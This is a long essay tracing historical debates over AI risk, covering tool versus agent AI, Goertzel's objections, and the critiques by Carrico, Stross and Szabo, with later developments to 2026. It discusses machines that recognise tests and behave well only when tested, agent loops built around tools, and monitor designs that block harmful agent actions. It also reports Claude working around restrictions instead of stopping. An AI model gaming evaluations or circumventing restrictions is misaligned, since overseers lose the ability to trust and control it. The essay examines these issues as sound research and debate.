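Readers kept asking the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, so in May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director at the time, discussed it by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype and who supported the institute. They continued arguing by email for six weeks and published the whole exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In May 2012 Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors.

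His best-known objection was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would act on the world by itself. He thought it could just as well be a tool that works out an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it.

### Google Maps and the last step

Karnofsky believed that practically all software could work like Google Maps, and that people should expect the same of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Google Maps compares several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because it has no goal of getting the driver anywhere.

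In one of his emails to Tallinn he sketched the program in a few lines of code. It has five steps.

1. Work out what the user wants and turn it into a scoring rule.
2. List the possible actions.
3. Predict the outcome of each action from a fixed set of data.
4. Score each predicted outcome and remember the action with the highest score.
5. Report that action, with a display that lets the user explore its likely effects.

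The program uses data D to predict the outcome P(a, D) of each action a, and a function U scores that outcome. The program then looks for the action a* with the highest score, U(P(a, D)). A tool shows a* to the user, while an agent carries it out. The earlier steps can be identical, so programmers who can separate choosing an action from carrying it out can build a program that only chooses.

Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from an AI kept in a box, since a tool has no goal of escaping. He also noticed that Omohundro's definition of AI already includes goals, so it can't be used to show that advanced AI will have them.

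Karnofsky told Tallinn that even such a tool would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted, including control of the world. But the remedy for that danger is to watch the owners, and research on giving machines good goals would do little to help.

### The loop and the prediction step

Tallinn first thanked Karnofsky for a scenario he had never considered. He wrote again the next day: "ah, i figured out the answer!" After a few days, Karnofsky said that they were learning more about each other's views by email than they had by voice.

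Tallinn answered that anyone could turn the tool into an agent with a trivial "master" program that asks the tool for the best next action, carries it out, and asks again. His example was a program that keeps requesting the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky accepted that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he didn't expect sensible people to do it. Seven months after Google announced its self-driving cars, he wrote that connecting Google Maps to your car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

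Tallinn also saw that rival groups would be tempted to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human. A machine that needs two seconds per step would finish a 1,000-step job in 33 minutes by itself. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each step, the same job would take almost nine hours. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner of such a machine would probably win anyway.

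Asked which part of the code worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function. A machine that can predict anything has to solve very hard problems, and he asked what would stop it from seizing more computers to do so. He called the function a rug under which Karnofsky had swept all the potential issues. Karnofsky replied that people predict the results of their actions without performing them, and that computers already evaluate complicated formulas without interfering in the world. This is a good answer if prediction is a fixed calculation, but it is less reassuring if the predictor has to write new programs or design experiments, as a human scientist would.

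Yudkowsky wrote a long reply in June 2012. He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that no planner could check every action. With ten options at each of twenty steps there are 10²⁰ plans, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years. A planner therefore has to take shortcuts, and the plan it reports depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's request.

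The last step also looked harder to him than it sounds. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, its users may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers might then reward the machine for explanations that turn out to be accurate. A LessWrong commenter had shown how this could go wrong, using the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he is certain to die soon, and he despairs and kills himself, which makes the forecast accurate and costs nothing.

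That machine chooses its words for their effect on the listener, which Karnofsky's design was meant to prevent. But a summary of a billion calculations has to leave out nearly all of them, and somebody must decide what to include. Yudkowsky was right that nobody had yet turned the English instruction "just report the answer" into a program.

Karnofsky tried to make the dispute more precise by discussing AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. He asked why people couldn't use AIXI's predictions without letting it act. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only what its own sensors will register. It makes these predictions by combining an enormous number of programs, and nothing inside them has to correspond to a person or a city that an engineer could display on a map. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software doesn't think the way he does either,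 yet programmers build good displays for it. Today's language models are closer to Yudkowsky's description, since they also learn by predicting data and their internal workings are just as hard to interpret.

By the end of the emails, both men could state their disagreement. Tallinn thought Karnofsky's dismissal of the institute's work depended on three assumptions: the first general AI would be a tool, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build an agent. He thought Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that all three were true, while he himself put the probability below 10%. If the three are equally likely and independent, a 99% chance of all three requires about 99.7% for each, while a 10% chance requires only 46%. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position, because he thought specialised AI would most likely make the institute's research obsolete before any general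 AI arrived. Even so, the two of them got further in six weeks of email than people did in most of the hour-long video dialogues.

### Taylor's law against machines that choose their ends

Ken Taylor proposed a version of the idea to Salamon on *Philosophy Talk*. He wanted a law: "Build no machine that can set their own ends." People could then have intelligent tools without superintelligent beings that had their own purposes. John Perry called the proposal the inverse of Immanuel Kant's teaching that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means.

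Salamon said that others had suggested this before, and that technically no clear line separates tools from things with their own ends. Taylor interrupted before she could explain. Salamon's example was evolution, which gave people small desires, such as a taste for sweet food, that helped them pass on their genes. Once people were clever enough, they satisfied those desires with artificial flavours and birth control. The example shows that a creature's goals can diverge from its designer's purpose as the creature gets cleverer, but not that a tool such as a calculator will ever develop goals of its own.

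A few minutes later Taylor returned to the subject, proposing a machine that could reason about how to reach a goal but never about which goal to choose, "so it's like a calculator". He thought such a machine would be no threat, but doubted that anything smarter than us and free to choose its own goals would tolerate us. Salamon didn't address the calculator proposal, but she answered his doubt by saying that engineers could give the machine humane values and that it would then want to keep them.

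Taylor had proposed two different rules, but nobody on stage had time to separate them. His law would bar machines from choosing their own ends. It would still allow a robot that someone has built to paint cars green, which is the kind of machine the institute feared. The other rule, suggested by his calculator, would limit machines to answering questions, which would make them tools in Karnofsky's sense.

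A LessWrong commenter put Salamon's point more sharply in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, asking how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal. Karnofsky's code contains an answer: the tool ends by displaying the plan, while the agent ends by executing it. This difference is real only as long as the user sometimes rejects the plan.

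### What the institute admitted

Tool AI was the second of three main objections in Karnofsky's post. The first was that even an AI with carefully chosen goals would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the argument for the AI's safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai, who had noted that cryptographers still find mistakes in proofs of security after decades of practice. Yudkowsky replied that human values have finite complexity, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those people would miss something. Neither could measure that probability, but Karnofsky's advice to experiment before trusting a theory was sound.

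The third objection was that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI would probably prove irrelevant. Programmers judged assistants such as Apple's Siri by how helpful they were, so making a system more intelligent and making it behave well might be the same job. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and was also on the 2011 phone call, had a similar doubt. He wondered whether the institute's picture of defusing a bomb was completely wrong, and whether trying to defuse it might set it off.

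Supporters of the institute had dismissed Karnofsky's objections as a layman's misunderstandings. He answered with a post that few people could have delivered aloud, and offered to read up to 50,000 words in reply if the institute officially approved them. He also criticised the organisation itself, which had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of a year's budget. He thought donors would help its mission more by withholding money than by giving it.

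Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, read a draft before publication. He agreed that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and he put the one about tool AI in the second group. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour.

In the comments, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly progress reports and several people watching its bank accounts. It expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. Newcomers could now learn the basics from a short series of plain articles, whereas the institute had previously sent them to the Sequences. All of these changes began before Karnofsky's post appeared, so the post can't have caused them, although he had raised some of the same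 points in a 2011 interview with the institute.

Yudkowsky commented that the improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser, who headed the institute, contradicted him in an unusually open exchange that its donors could read. He said that many of the improvements had cost almost nothing and that his list of open research problems had taken 16 hours to write. He blamed "a gap in general rationality" at the institute.

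The research changed too. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky planned to describe the open problems of Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps first on Facebook, while colleagues organised workshops for mathematicians. Christiano was developing a result from one workshop on how a reasoning system can assign probabilities to statements about itself. The result is relevant to the obstacle Yudkowsky had described to Baez, but not to tool AI.

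Karnofsky, too, wrote in September 2016 that he had changed his mind on three issues, one of which was the importance of risks from advanced AI. His organisation made its first grant to MIRI that year, with the reservations already described, so he had come to share much of the institute's worry without accepting its research programme. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

### Nobody would build a mind at random

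Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had held the title of director of research at the institute, which had also helped fund OpenCog, his project to build a general AI. In October 2010, readers influenced by the institute filled the comments on his blog with pleas for the project to fail. One wrote that anybody who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) replied that anyone who held back a beneficial AI on speculative grounds was killing his grandma.

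Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He accepted that AI could do so but denied that anyone had shown it to be likely. He could find no clear statement of the argument, so he wrote one himself. His version held that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, and that human values are so complex and fragile that a rough copy of them would soon go wrong. It also held that an AI at a certain level would probably improve itself very fast and, unless it began with a provably safe design, would end up with no respect for people's right to exist.

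Goertzel found the claim about random minds fairly plausible and the rest much less so. Human values have changed greatly over history, which suggested to him that they are robust. He also doubted that a proof of safety was possible, because it would need assumptions about physics, which scientists revise, and an exact definition of safety, which nobody has.

Goertzel made his main point most clearly in a written dialogue with Muehlhauser between January and March 2012 (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). He recalled that Salamon, in a 2010 guest lecture to his students, had called disaster almost certain without a theory of Friendliness and supported this with the argument about random minds. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He meant to give his AI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human design, and then raise it carefully.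 He said she fell back on the position that some risk remained and it was better to be safe than sorry.

The objection is correct, though limited, and it can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose one possible mind in a billion would treat people well, and all of those minds would pass a developer's tests, along with one in a million of the others. A random mind that passed would still have only about one chance in a thousand of being safe. If good design had given the mind an even chance of being safe before testing, passing the same tests would cut the chance that it was unsafe to about one in a million.

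But everything then depends on the tests. If a machine is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and a dangerous one can recognise tests and behaves well in half of them, a machine that passes one test still has a one in three chance of being dangerous. The institute's argument is stronger when it is about well-meaning developers who can check what a machine does but not what it is aiming at, and Goertzel's reply about random minds doesn't address that version.

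Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, made a related objection in another of Muehlhauser's dialogues that year. The systems he designed learn from experience, with too little knowledge and too little time, so their behaviour depends on their upbringing as well as their initial program. He thought nobody could prove such a system safe in advance, and that educating it properly mattered more. The weak point of this approach is that an upbringing that works for a child would do little for a crocodile, because children are born with brains that evolution has prepared for learning from parents.

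Companies have since followed a path closer to Goertzel's and Wang's than to the institute's. They train models on human writing and then shape the models' behaviour with examples and feedback. Goertzel had also proposed building early systems and studying their ethics by experiment, after which humanity would decide collectively whether to continue or pause. Researchers now do such experiments, but humanity has not made that collective decision.

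### Getting the argument into one place

Goertzel complained that when he asked for the argument, people told him he would find it on LessWrong if he studied the site long and hard enough. A link to the site was not an adequate answer, because no single page contained the argument.

In the 2012 dialogue Muehlhauser conceded that although the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the steps. He also wished that his colleagues had produced something like Chalmers's paper on the Singularity ten years earlier.

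At the time, he could offer a paper he had written with Salamon, which argued that human-level AI was a substantial possibility before 2100, that much cleverer machines would probably follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value. Goertzel agreed with nearly all of it and found it unexciting. His critics had been making a stronger claim in his comment threads. The written exchange had shown that the institute's supporters claimed more in conversation than its staff were ready to defend in print.

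The dialogue format worked less well for philosophy. Goertzel called a machine whose goal is to turn all matter into images of Mickey Mouse "stupid" and out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser asked several times what that meant, and Goertzel admitted he couldn't define it precisely. One frustrated reader wondered whether such exchanges should always include a third person to translate.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* finally supplied the book-length case in 2014. He treated tools as a separate category, alongside oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands and sovereigns that act freely. Tallinn had passed an early version of this classification, without the tools, to Karnofsky in 2011. Goertzel, who in 2010 had counted Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea, no longer had to construct his opponents' case himself. In a journal article also titled *Superintelligence*,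 Goertzel (2015) spent 33 pages on the book and still disagreed.

### How tools became agents

For a while events seemed to favour Karnofsky. The first widely used language models took in text and gave back text, and a person decided what to do with it. A post of April 2023, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, asked who had been right, and gave Karnofsky credit for making a prediction at all. One reader thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the models were far more general than the defenders of tools had expected and far less like agents than their critics had expected. Another answered that agents were coming by default, and that he would count himself very wrong if the best systems were still "basically autocomplete" in five years.

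By then hobbyists had already written the loop Tallinn described. Auto-GPT, which appeared within weeks of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, prompted the model for a plan, carried out the next step, gave the model the result and prompted it again. Somebody soon gave a version of Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. Tallinn was right that adding the loop is trivial and that someone will choose a terrible goal, although this model was too weak to achieve it.

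Companies then built much better loops, because customers want a program that fixes the software more than one that explains how to fix it. The post quotes Gwern, who had predicted this. He argued that tools would be less intelligent and less valuable than agents, because a system that can choose what to look up, try or calculate next learns more than one that waits for a person to choose. Yudkowsky had made the commercial part of this argument in 2012, when he wrote that most software already acts without asking. His example was a car, which changes its fuel mix without the driver's permission.

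Karnofsky's code also turned out to be a poor description of language models. He expected people to understand intelligence first and then program it, with prediction and scoring in separate functions. A language model has no such parts for a programmer to separate, and further training shapes how it plans as well as how it answers. The institute's idea of a machine with a goal written into its code doesn't describe language models any better.

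His claim that a tool is safer than an agent has lasted better. In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would look for explanations of data and answer questions with probabilities. That June, Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. In spring 2025 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also argued for powerful tools that lack at least one of high intelligence, generality and autonomy.

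Bengio's design takes Tallinn's objection into account, since it assumes that other people will keep building agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposes will cause serious harm, and block any action whose probability is above a set limit. If the limit is one in a million and an agent takes a million actions a day, each just under it, the chance that at least one causes serious harm that day could still be as high as 63%. The limit therefore has to be very low and the estimates very accurate, so Tallinn's question about what happens inside the prediction function still applies. The companies that sell agents would also have to agree to install the Scientist AI.

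## Critics who wrote on their own blogs

Karnofsky posted his critique on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would almost certainly see it. Several other critics wrote for their own readers. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, attacked futurists on his blog Amor Mundi. Nick Szabo, a programmer who also wrote about law and economics, did the same on Unenumerated. The novelist Charles Stross and The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, also had blogs. Supporters of the AI risk argument had to look for these posts to answer them, and Michael Anissimov, who later defended the institute on *Philosophy Talk*, did so repeatedly.

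### Carrico on who controls the technology

Carrico objected to what he called "superlative" talk about technology. He accepted that new technology would bring sweeping change, but he complained that futurists treated technology as a force that acts by itself and gave it the kind of meaning that people used to find in religion.

In *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007), he argued that people decide what a technology does when they fund, regulate, sell and adopt it. The world already has the technical means to end poverty, he wrote, but greed, laziness and entrenched power stand in the way. A new invention would face the same obstacles, because "technodevelopmental outcomes express politics, they don't circumvent them." In his view, talk of distant superintelligence distracts people from decisions that others are making now.

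A sympathetic commenter gave a clearer example than any of Carrico's. Some enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to end water shortages by covering deserts with solar panels to power desalination. The commenter replied that access to water is a political and economic problem, so cheaper machinery wouldn't solve it, and that the plan would fail its first environmental review.

In *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* (2007), Carrico wrote that futurist talk favours technical elites and makes corporate and military competition seem natural, so even people who dislike the powerful can end up helping them. He didn't think futurists were plotting against democracy.

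Nick Tarleton, a young supporter of the institute's ideas, made the best reply in the comments on *Still More on Superlativity* (2007). He argued that if a small group with modest resources could build a very powerful AI, it might gain an enormous advantage before politics caught up. Whether that could happen was largely a technical question, he said, and studying the psychology of the people asking it wouldn't settle it. Carrico answered that no fringe group would manage it alone, and that he was more interested in how such talk was affecting current politics. He had defended ridicule as "a perfectly appropriate response to the ridiculous" when a commenter on his earlier post complained that he was mocking arguments instead of dealing with them.

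Anissimov replied to the point about democracy that advocates would lobby the public openly, and that democratic societies could guide the use of AI or reject it altogether. But in the same comment he hoped that not too many people would take self-improving AI seriously, since more projects would mean more danger. Those positions are hard to reconcile, because voters can't guide a technology they don't take seriously. *Democracy at the Transhumapalooza* (2007) lists "self-appointed technocratic elitism" among Carrico's charges, and Anissimov had given him some evidence for it.

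#### The graduate student's milestones

The most patient visitor was a graduate student interested in effective charity. He asked Carrico and his regular readers what AI would have to do before work on its safety made sense. His suggestions included translating better than nine out of ten human translators, recognising objects better than people can, and proving major open problems in mathematics, which machines have since done. Jim Fehlinger, a regular on Carrico's side, agreed that those would be "pretty interesting developments".

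The student also said he wouldn't wait for them, because some preparations take decades and doubt is a reason to spend less rather than nothing. If nine in ten new HIV drugs fail in trials, he argued, an untested drug is still worth a tenth as much as a certain success. Fehlinger replied that it was unhealthy to expect to have any effect on the probability of human extinction, and suggested that the student might benefit from therapy or a mood stabiliser.

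In another thread on Amor Mundi, the student restated Carrico's views in ten points and responded to each. He conceded that enthusiasts gave too little weight to the doubts of mainstream scientists, and that ordinary companies, universities and governments would probably develop the major technologies. He also offered to pay for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, which was still an unusual idea at the time.

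Carrico's response was more substantial this time. He did not object to democratic deliberation about existential risks, but he thought talk about them had begun to resemble talk about terrorism, which governments were using to justify more police power and more public money for the already rich. He still refused to discuss whether superintelligence was feasible until its advocates knew what the word "intelligent" meant.

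In January 2008, Yudkowsky commented under *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* with a link to his post on fictional evidence, which he said dealt with the usual arguments for using fiction to picture the future. Carrico summed up the comment as the word "me" repeated about twenty times. A reader who had saved more than 200 items by Yudkowsky and nearly 70 by Carrico hoped the two would talk. Carrico said he had read the institute's book-length treatment of Friendly AI and saw no need to go deeper.

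Although Carrico wrote away from the main venues, people came to his blog to answer him, and he and his regulars turned most of them away. Others were friendlier to his argument. P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism* reprinted his summary of it, and the physicist Richard Jones recommended the phrase "superlative technology discourse" in Soft Machines' *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism*. Anissimov also wrote Jones a long reply.

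#### What happened to the forecasts

In October 2007 Carrico predicted that anyone looking for "Robot Gods" in twenty years would still find them on the science fiction shelves. He thought that, of Yudkowsky and Drexler, only Drexler was likely to be remembered. The twenty years end in ten months. Yudkowsky has since had a nonfiction bestseller about superintelligence, and heads of government discuss the subject at summits.

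Anissimov had expected majorities to fund research into AI of the kind Yudkowsky described. Anissimov was right about the interest in the technology, but the money came mostly from companies and their investors. No electorate voted on whether they should spend it, so Carrico was right to worry about who would make the decisions.

### Present harms and concentrated power

Carrico's objection has returned in the dispute between researchers who study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, and those who worry about extinction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* calls the choice between these concerns perhaps the central debate about AI over a two-year period. People on the first side often call the extinction risk "hype" or "marketing" and argue, much as Carrico did, that it draws attention away from people AI is hurting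 today.

Attention is limited, so this criticism has some merit. But a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for its own benefit. The two sides also need many of the same laws. For example, the liability in the draft SAFE AI Act would apply whether a model sent the police a false tip or did something far worse.

Some people who expect the machines Carrico ridiculed share his concern about power. dw2's *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), a futurist's set of notes, argues that the few people who will control near-human-level AI are a catastrophic risk in themselves, and that they deserve as much attention as the problem of controlling the AI.

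This version is stronger than the original. Carrico's political argument matters more if he was wrong about the technology, because the owners of AI that can do most kinds of work need far fewer people to cooperate with them, including the workers and officials who might otherwise refuse. If AI can't do much, owning it brings little power, and his warning is mainly about hype.

### The New Atlantis on what reason can settle

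Yudkowsky asked the audience at the 2009 Singularity Summit why the country spent millions on football and so little on threats to human survival. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk on its blog and objected that people don't agree on which threats deserve the money. It argued that such choices involve values "beyond the reach of mere rationality", so scientists can't make them for everyone else, and that politics exists to settle them. The writer also defended football, arguing that a society that spent everything on survival would lose sight of what it was living for.

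A reader answered that a good homeowner insures his house. The comparison supports both sides. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has one chance in a thousand of burning down each year. The average loss is $300 a year, and ignoring that figure is a mistake whatever the owner values. But whether he should pay $350 or $600 for insurance depends on how much he dreads losing the house, which he can't calculate. The likelihood of an AI disaster is similarly a question of fact, on which Yudkowsky's lessons about bias might help, but how much football to give up for a given reduction in that risk depends on what a person values.

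The objection weakens the AI risk argument less than the writer may have thought, because the argument starts from nearly the same premise, that intelligence doesn't produce good values. The New Atlantis and Yudkowsky disagreed about human politics, and there the writer had a point. Somebody has to choose the values that go into a machine, and being good at probability doesn't entitle anyone to choose for everybody. The writer anticipated a later concern, since a few companies now decide how their models behave with more than a billion people.

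Anissimov criticised this blog too. In *Looking for Serious Debate*, The New Atlantis called some of his comments "practically illiterate", complained that he had attributed a post to the wrong writer, and said that labelling an argument "religious" was lazy. Yudkowsky's side had often made that last complaint about its own critics. But another post on the blog reports that Anissimov had described a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking and credited the blog, and an essay by a Professor Rubin, with prompting him. Pigliucci and Yudkowsky never got such a concession from each other. The blog welcomed it, though it mocked Anissimov for finding it "unacceptable" that rifle bullets damage the human body.

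### Stross on why anyone would build one

Charles Stross had written a novel about the Singularity, *Accelerando*, and was tired of readers who assumed he believed in it. Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009) records an early exchange between him and Anissimov, who argued that a Singularity was very likely for any species that survived long enough to enhance its own intelligence. In June 2011, Stross set out his reasons for doubt in *Three arguments against the singularity* (Stross, 2011).

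His main argument was that designers would build an AI without laziness, moods or "motivations of its own". Human intelligence evolved along with the human body because it helped our ancestors survive, and much of what came with it is useless in a machine meant to do work. People want computers that understand them and can take a hint, but not a car that argues about where to go or a robot housekeeper that watches sport all day. He thought designers also had an ethical reason to leave these traits out, because switching off a conscious program might be murder.

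Stross also described a safer design, which he had used in a novel. An AI's sense of self could centre on the person it serves, so it would feel that person's needs as its own and be no more likely to attack its owner than people are to shoot themselves. He expected AI to have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

A commenter called Simon replied that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences". This is a good answer, because Stross's argument depended on nearly everybody holding back. If 2,000 teams could build such a machine and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wanting to, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 86%.

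In *Stross on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called Stross's post "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He wrote that most thoughtful believers would agree that designers would leave out human failings, but that this doesn't show when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, or whether the growth will be local. One of Hanson's readers then quoted a comment in which Stross said he wasn't convinced that the Singularity wouldn't happen, and was just "deathly tired" of fans asking when they could upload themselves.

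Neither Simon nor Hanson used the most damaging reply, which follows from Omohundro's chess robot example. A machine that treats its owner's needs as its own still has a reason to gather resources and stay switched on, so that it can meet those needs. It might also serve them badly, because a person can want both to smoke and to quit, and the machine has to choose which to help with.

Stross was right about the products, since companies do sell helpful assistants. But customers also want a job finished, and an assistant built to finish jobs can show some of the stubbornness he thought designers would leave out. In most of the unintended actions that Anthropic reported in October 2026, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Stross's ethical worry anticipated today's research on AI welfare, but it has not held developers back as he expected.

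### Szabo on specialised machines

Szabo wrote his critique around the beginning of 2011 because friends kept bringing up the Singularity. He thought it perfectly reasonable that computers would help improve computers, but he objected to the ideas of general intelligence and runaway growth.

Szabo argued from physics that exponential growth cannot last. Computing needs matter, and since nothing travels faster than light, the region a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. A quantity that doubles every two years multiplies by about a million billion in a century, while one that grows with the cube of time grows only eightfold between its hundredth year and its two-hundredth. Every exponential curve must therefore bend into an S. A commenter replied that the physical limits are so remote they might as well be infinite. Caplan's argument had faced the same difficulty, and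 Szabo gave no reason to think the curve would flatten near human ability.

Szabo's argument about generality was more original. Adam Smith had observed that workers produce more when they specialise, and Szabo thought the same was true of software. A fully general learner assumes nothing about the world, so it has to check every possible rule. If 40 yes-or-no choices define the right rule, there are about a trillion candidates. A specialised program with 30 of those choices already built in needs to check only 1,024. Szabo concluded that a general AI wouldn't even be a close competitor in a market full of such specialists.

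Szabo's readers challenged this. One argued that a general learner also becomes more specialised as evidence rules out possibilities. He or she also pointed out that people are slow, general and ignorant of how their computers work, yet use specialised tools very well. Szabo replied that people aren't general either. He saw the mind as a collection of special techniques that we get from our genes, parents and schooling. The thread ran to 68 comments and examined the question as closely as many threads on LessWrong did.

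#### The test of 2026

Szabo's view of generality has not held up so far, since the same models now write software, prove theorems and answer legal questions. His calculation was sound for a learner that starts from nothing. A language model does start that way, but training on the writing of millions of specialists soon gives it much of the head start he thought only a specialised program could have.

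Specialised programs still have roughly the role that his critic described. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins that showed signs of binding to their targets. Biologists usually use specialised models for this work, and such models also helped supply sequences and pick candidates in this study.

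The curve hasn't flattened yet either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict text to measure their progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), it calculated that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than over the previous four years. This doesn't refute Szabo, because an S-curve is steepest in the middle, but it gives no sign that the top is close.

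Szabo's view of programs that learn by trial and error has held up much better. He had worked with such programs and found that they succeed only where a computer can simulate the problem accurately and score each attempt. He expected large gains in those areas and small ones elsewhere. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. But progress on messier work has not been small. On the Remote Labor Index, which compares AI agents' work on real freelance projects with a professional's, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is far from mastery, but the best agent had scored 2.5% a year earlier.

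#### Malware, horses and the burden of proof

Szabo argued that the only useful questions about dangerous software were about computer security. He expected the threat to come from malware that specialised in breaking into systems, long before anything like a general AI existed. He was right to be concerned, but wrong to expect the threat to come from specialised programs. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%. Most of the skill seems to come with general ability, which makes it very hard to remove.

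A commenter called Emile pointed out that if specialised machines took over the work, people might be displaced as horses had been. Szabo answered that horses had owned nothing, whereas people could own shares in the machines and live on the income. This raised Carrico's question of who benefits. Szabo said that anyone without shares could polish the owners' nails or entertain them until they had saved enough to buy some.

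He also thought that anyone who wanted money to prevent an AI catastrophe had to show that it was likely, because a risk that people guess at 1% might just as easily be a thousandth of that, and people can imagine endless other disasters. Nielsen, by contrast, wrote in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011) that he could respect a probability for artificial intelligence anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, but that a figure of 0.01 would require a deep insight into human thought that nobody yet had.

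Both positions are reasonable, and together they leave a very wide range of risk estimates. If a catastrophe needed three steps, each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 given the ones before, the overall risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. Szabo was right that such numbers can't justify much confidence, but they are no reason to ignore the danger, since some cheap research into it would have been worthwhile even if the risk were close to 0.1%.

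### Whether institutions set the pace

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan now hold a view that keeps some of what Carrico and Szabo got right, without their doubts about the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, which is close to Szabo's point about simulation.

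This argument is persuasive about hospitals, schools and courts, where a better model still has to wait for new rules, training and trust. It is less persuasive about a laboratory that uses AI for its own research, since the laboratory can change its methods without asking anyone. Nor is it very reassuring about attacks, because a hacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to adopt AI. Kapoor and his colleagues want institutional reform and much more work on society's resilience, which would help against attacks, but if institutions change as slowly as they argue, those defences will be slow to build too.

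## Surveys and text studies of how the arguments travelled

Szabo wrote about the Singularity because his friends kept bringing it up, but he didn't say where they had heard of it. Few people in these debates recorded how the argument had reached them. The philosopher David Chalmers did, and he also wrote up the argument for an academic journal, so we can compare what he found online with what other academics later discussed.

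### From a website to a philosophy journal

Chalmers started thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in the AI laboratory of Douglas Hofstadter. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he recalled feeling that he had thought of it himself, though he suspected that a 1988 book by Hans Moravec or some other source had influenced him. He argued for the idea on Australian television in 1996. A year later, he found the name "singularity" for it on Yudkowsky's website, along with the further suggestion that machines might get faster and cleverer at the same time.

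Yudkowsky's 1996 extension started from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. If machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years, but the machines then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … never passes four years. Chalmers quoted this argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which grew out of his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and noted that the laws of physics would stop the doublings from continuing for ever. His own argument, which didn't depend on Yudkowsky's, had three steps, each of which holds unless a disaster or a decision prevents it.

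1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

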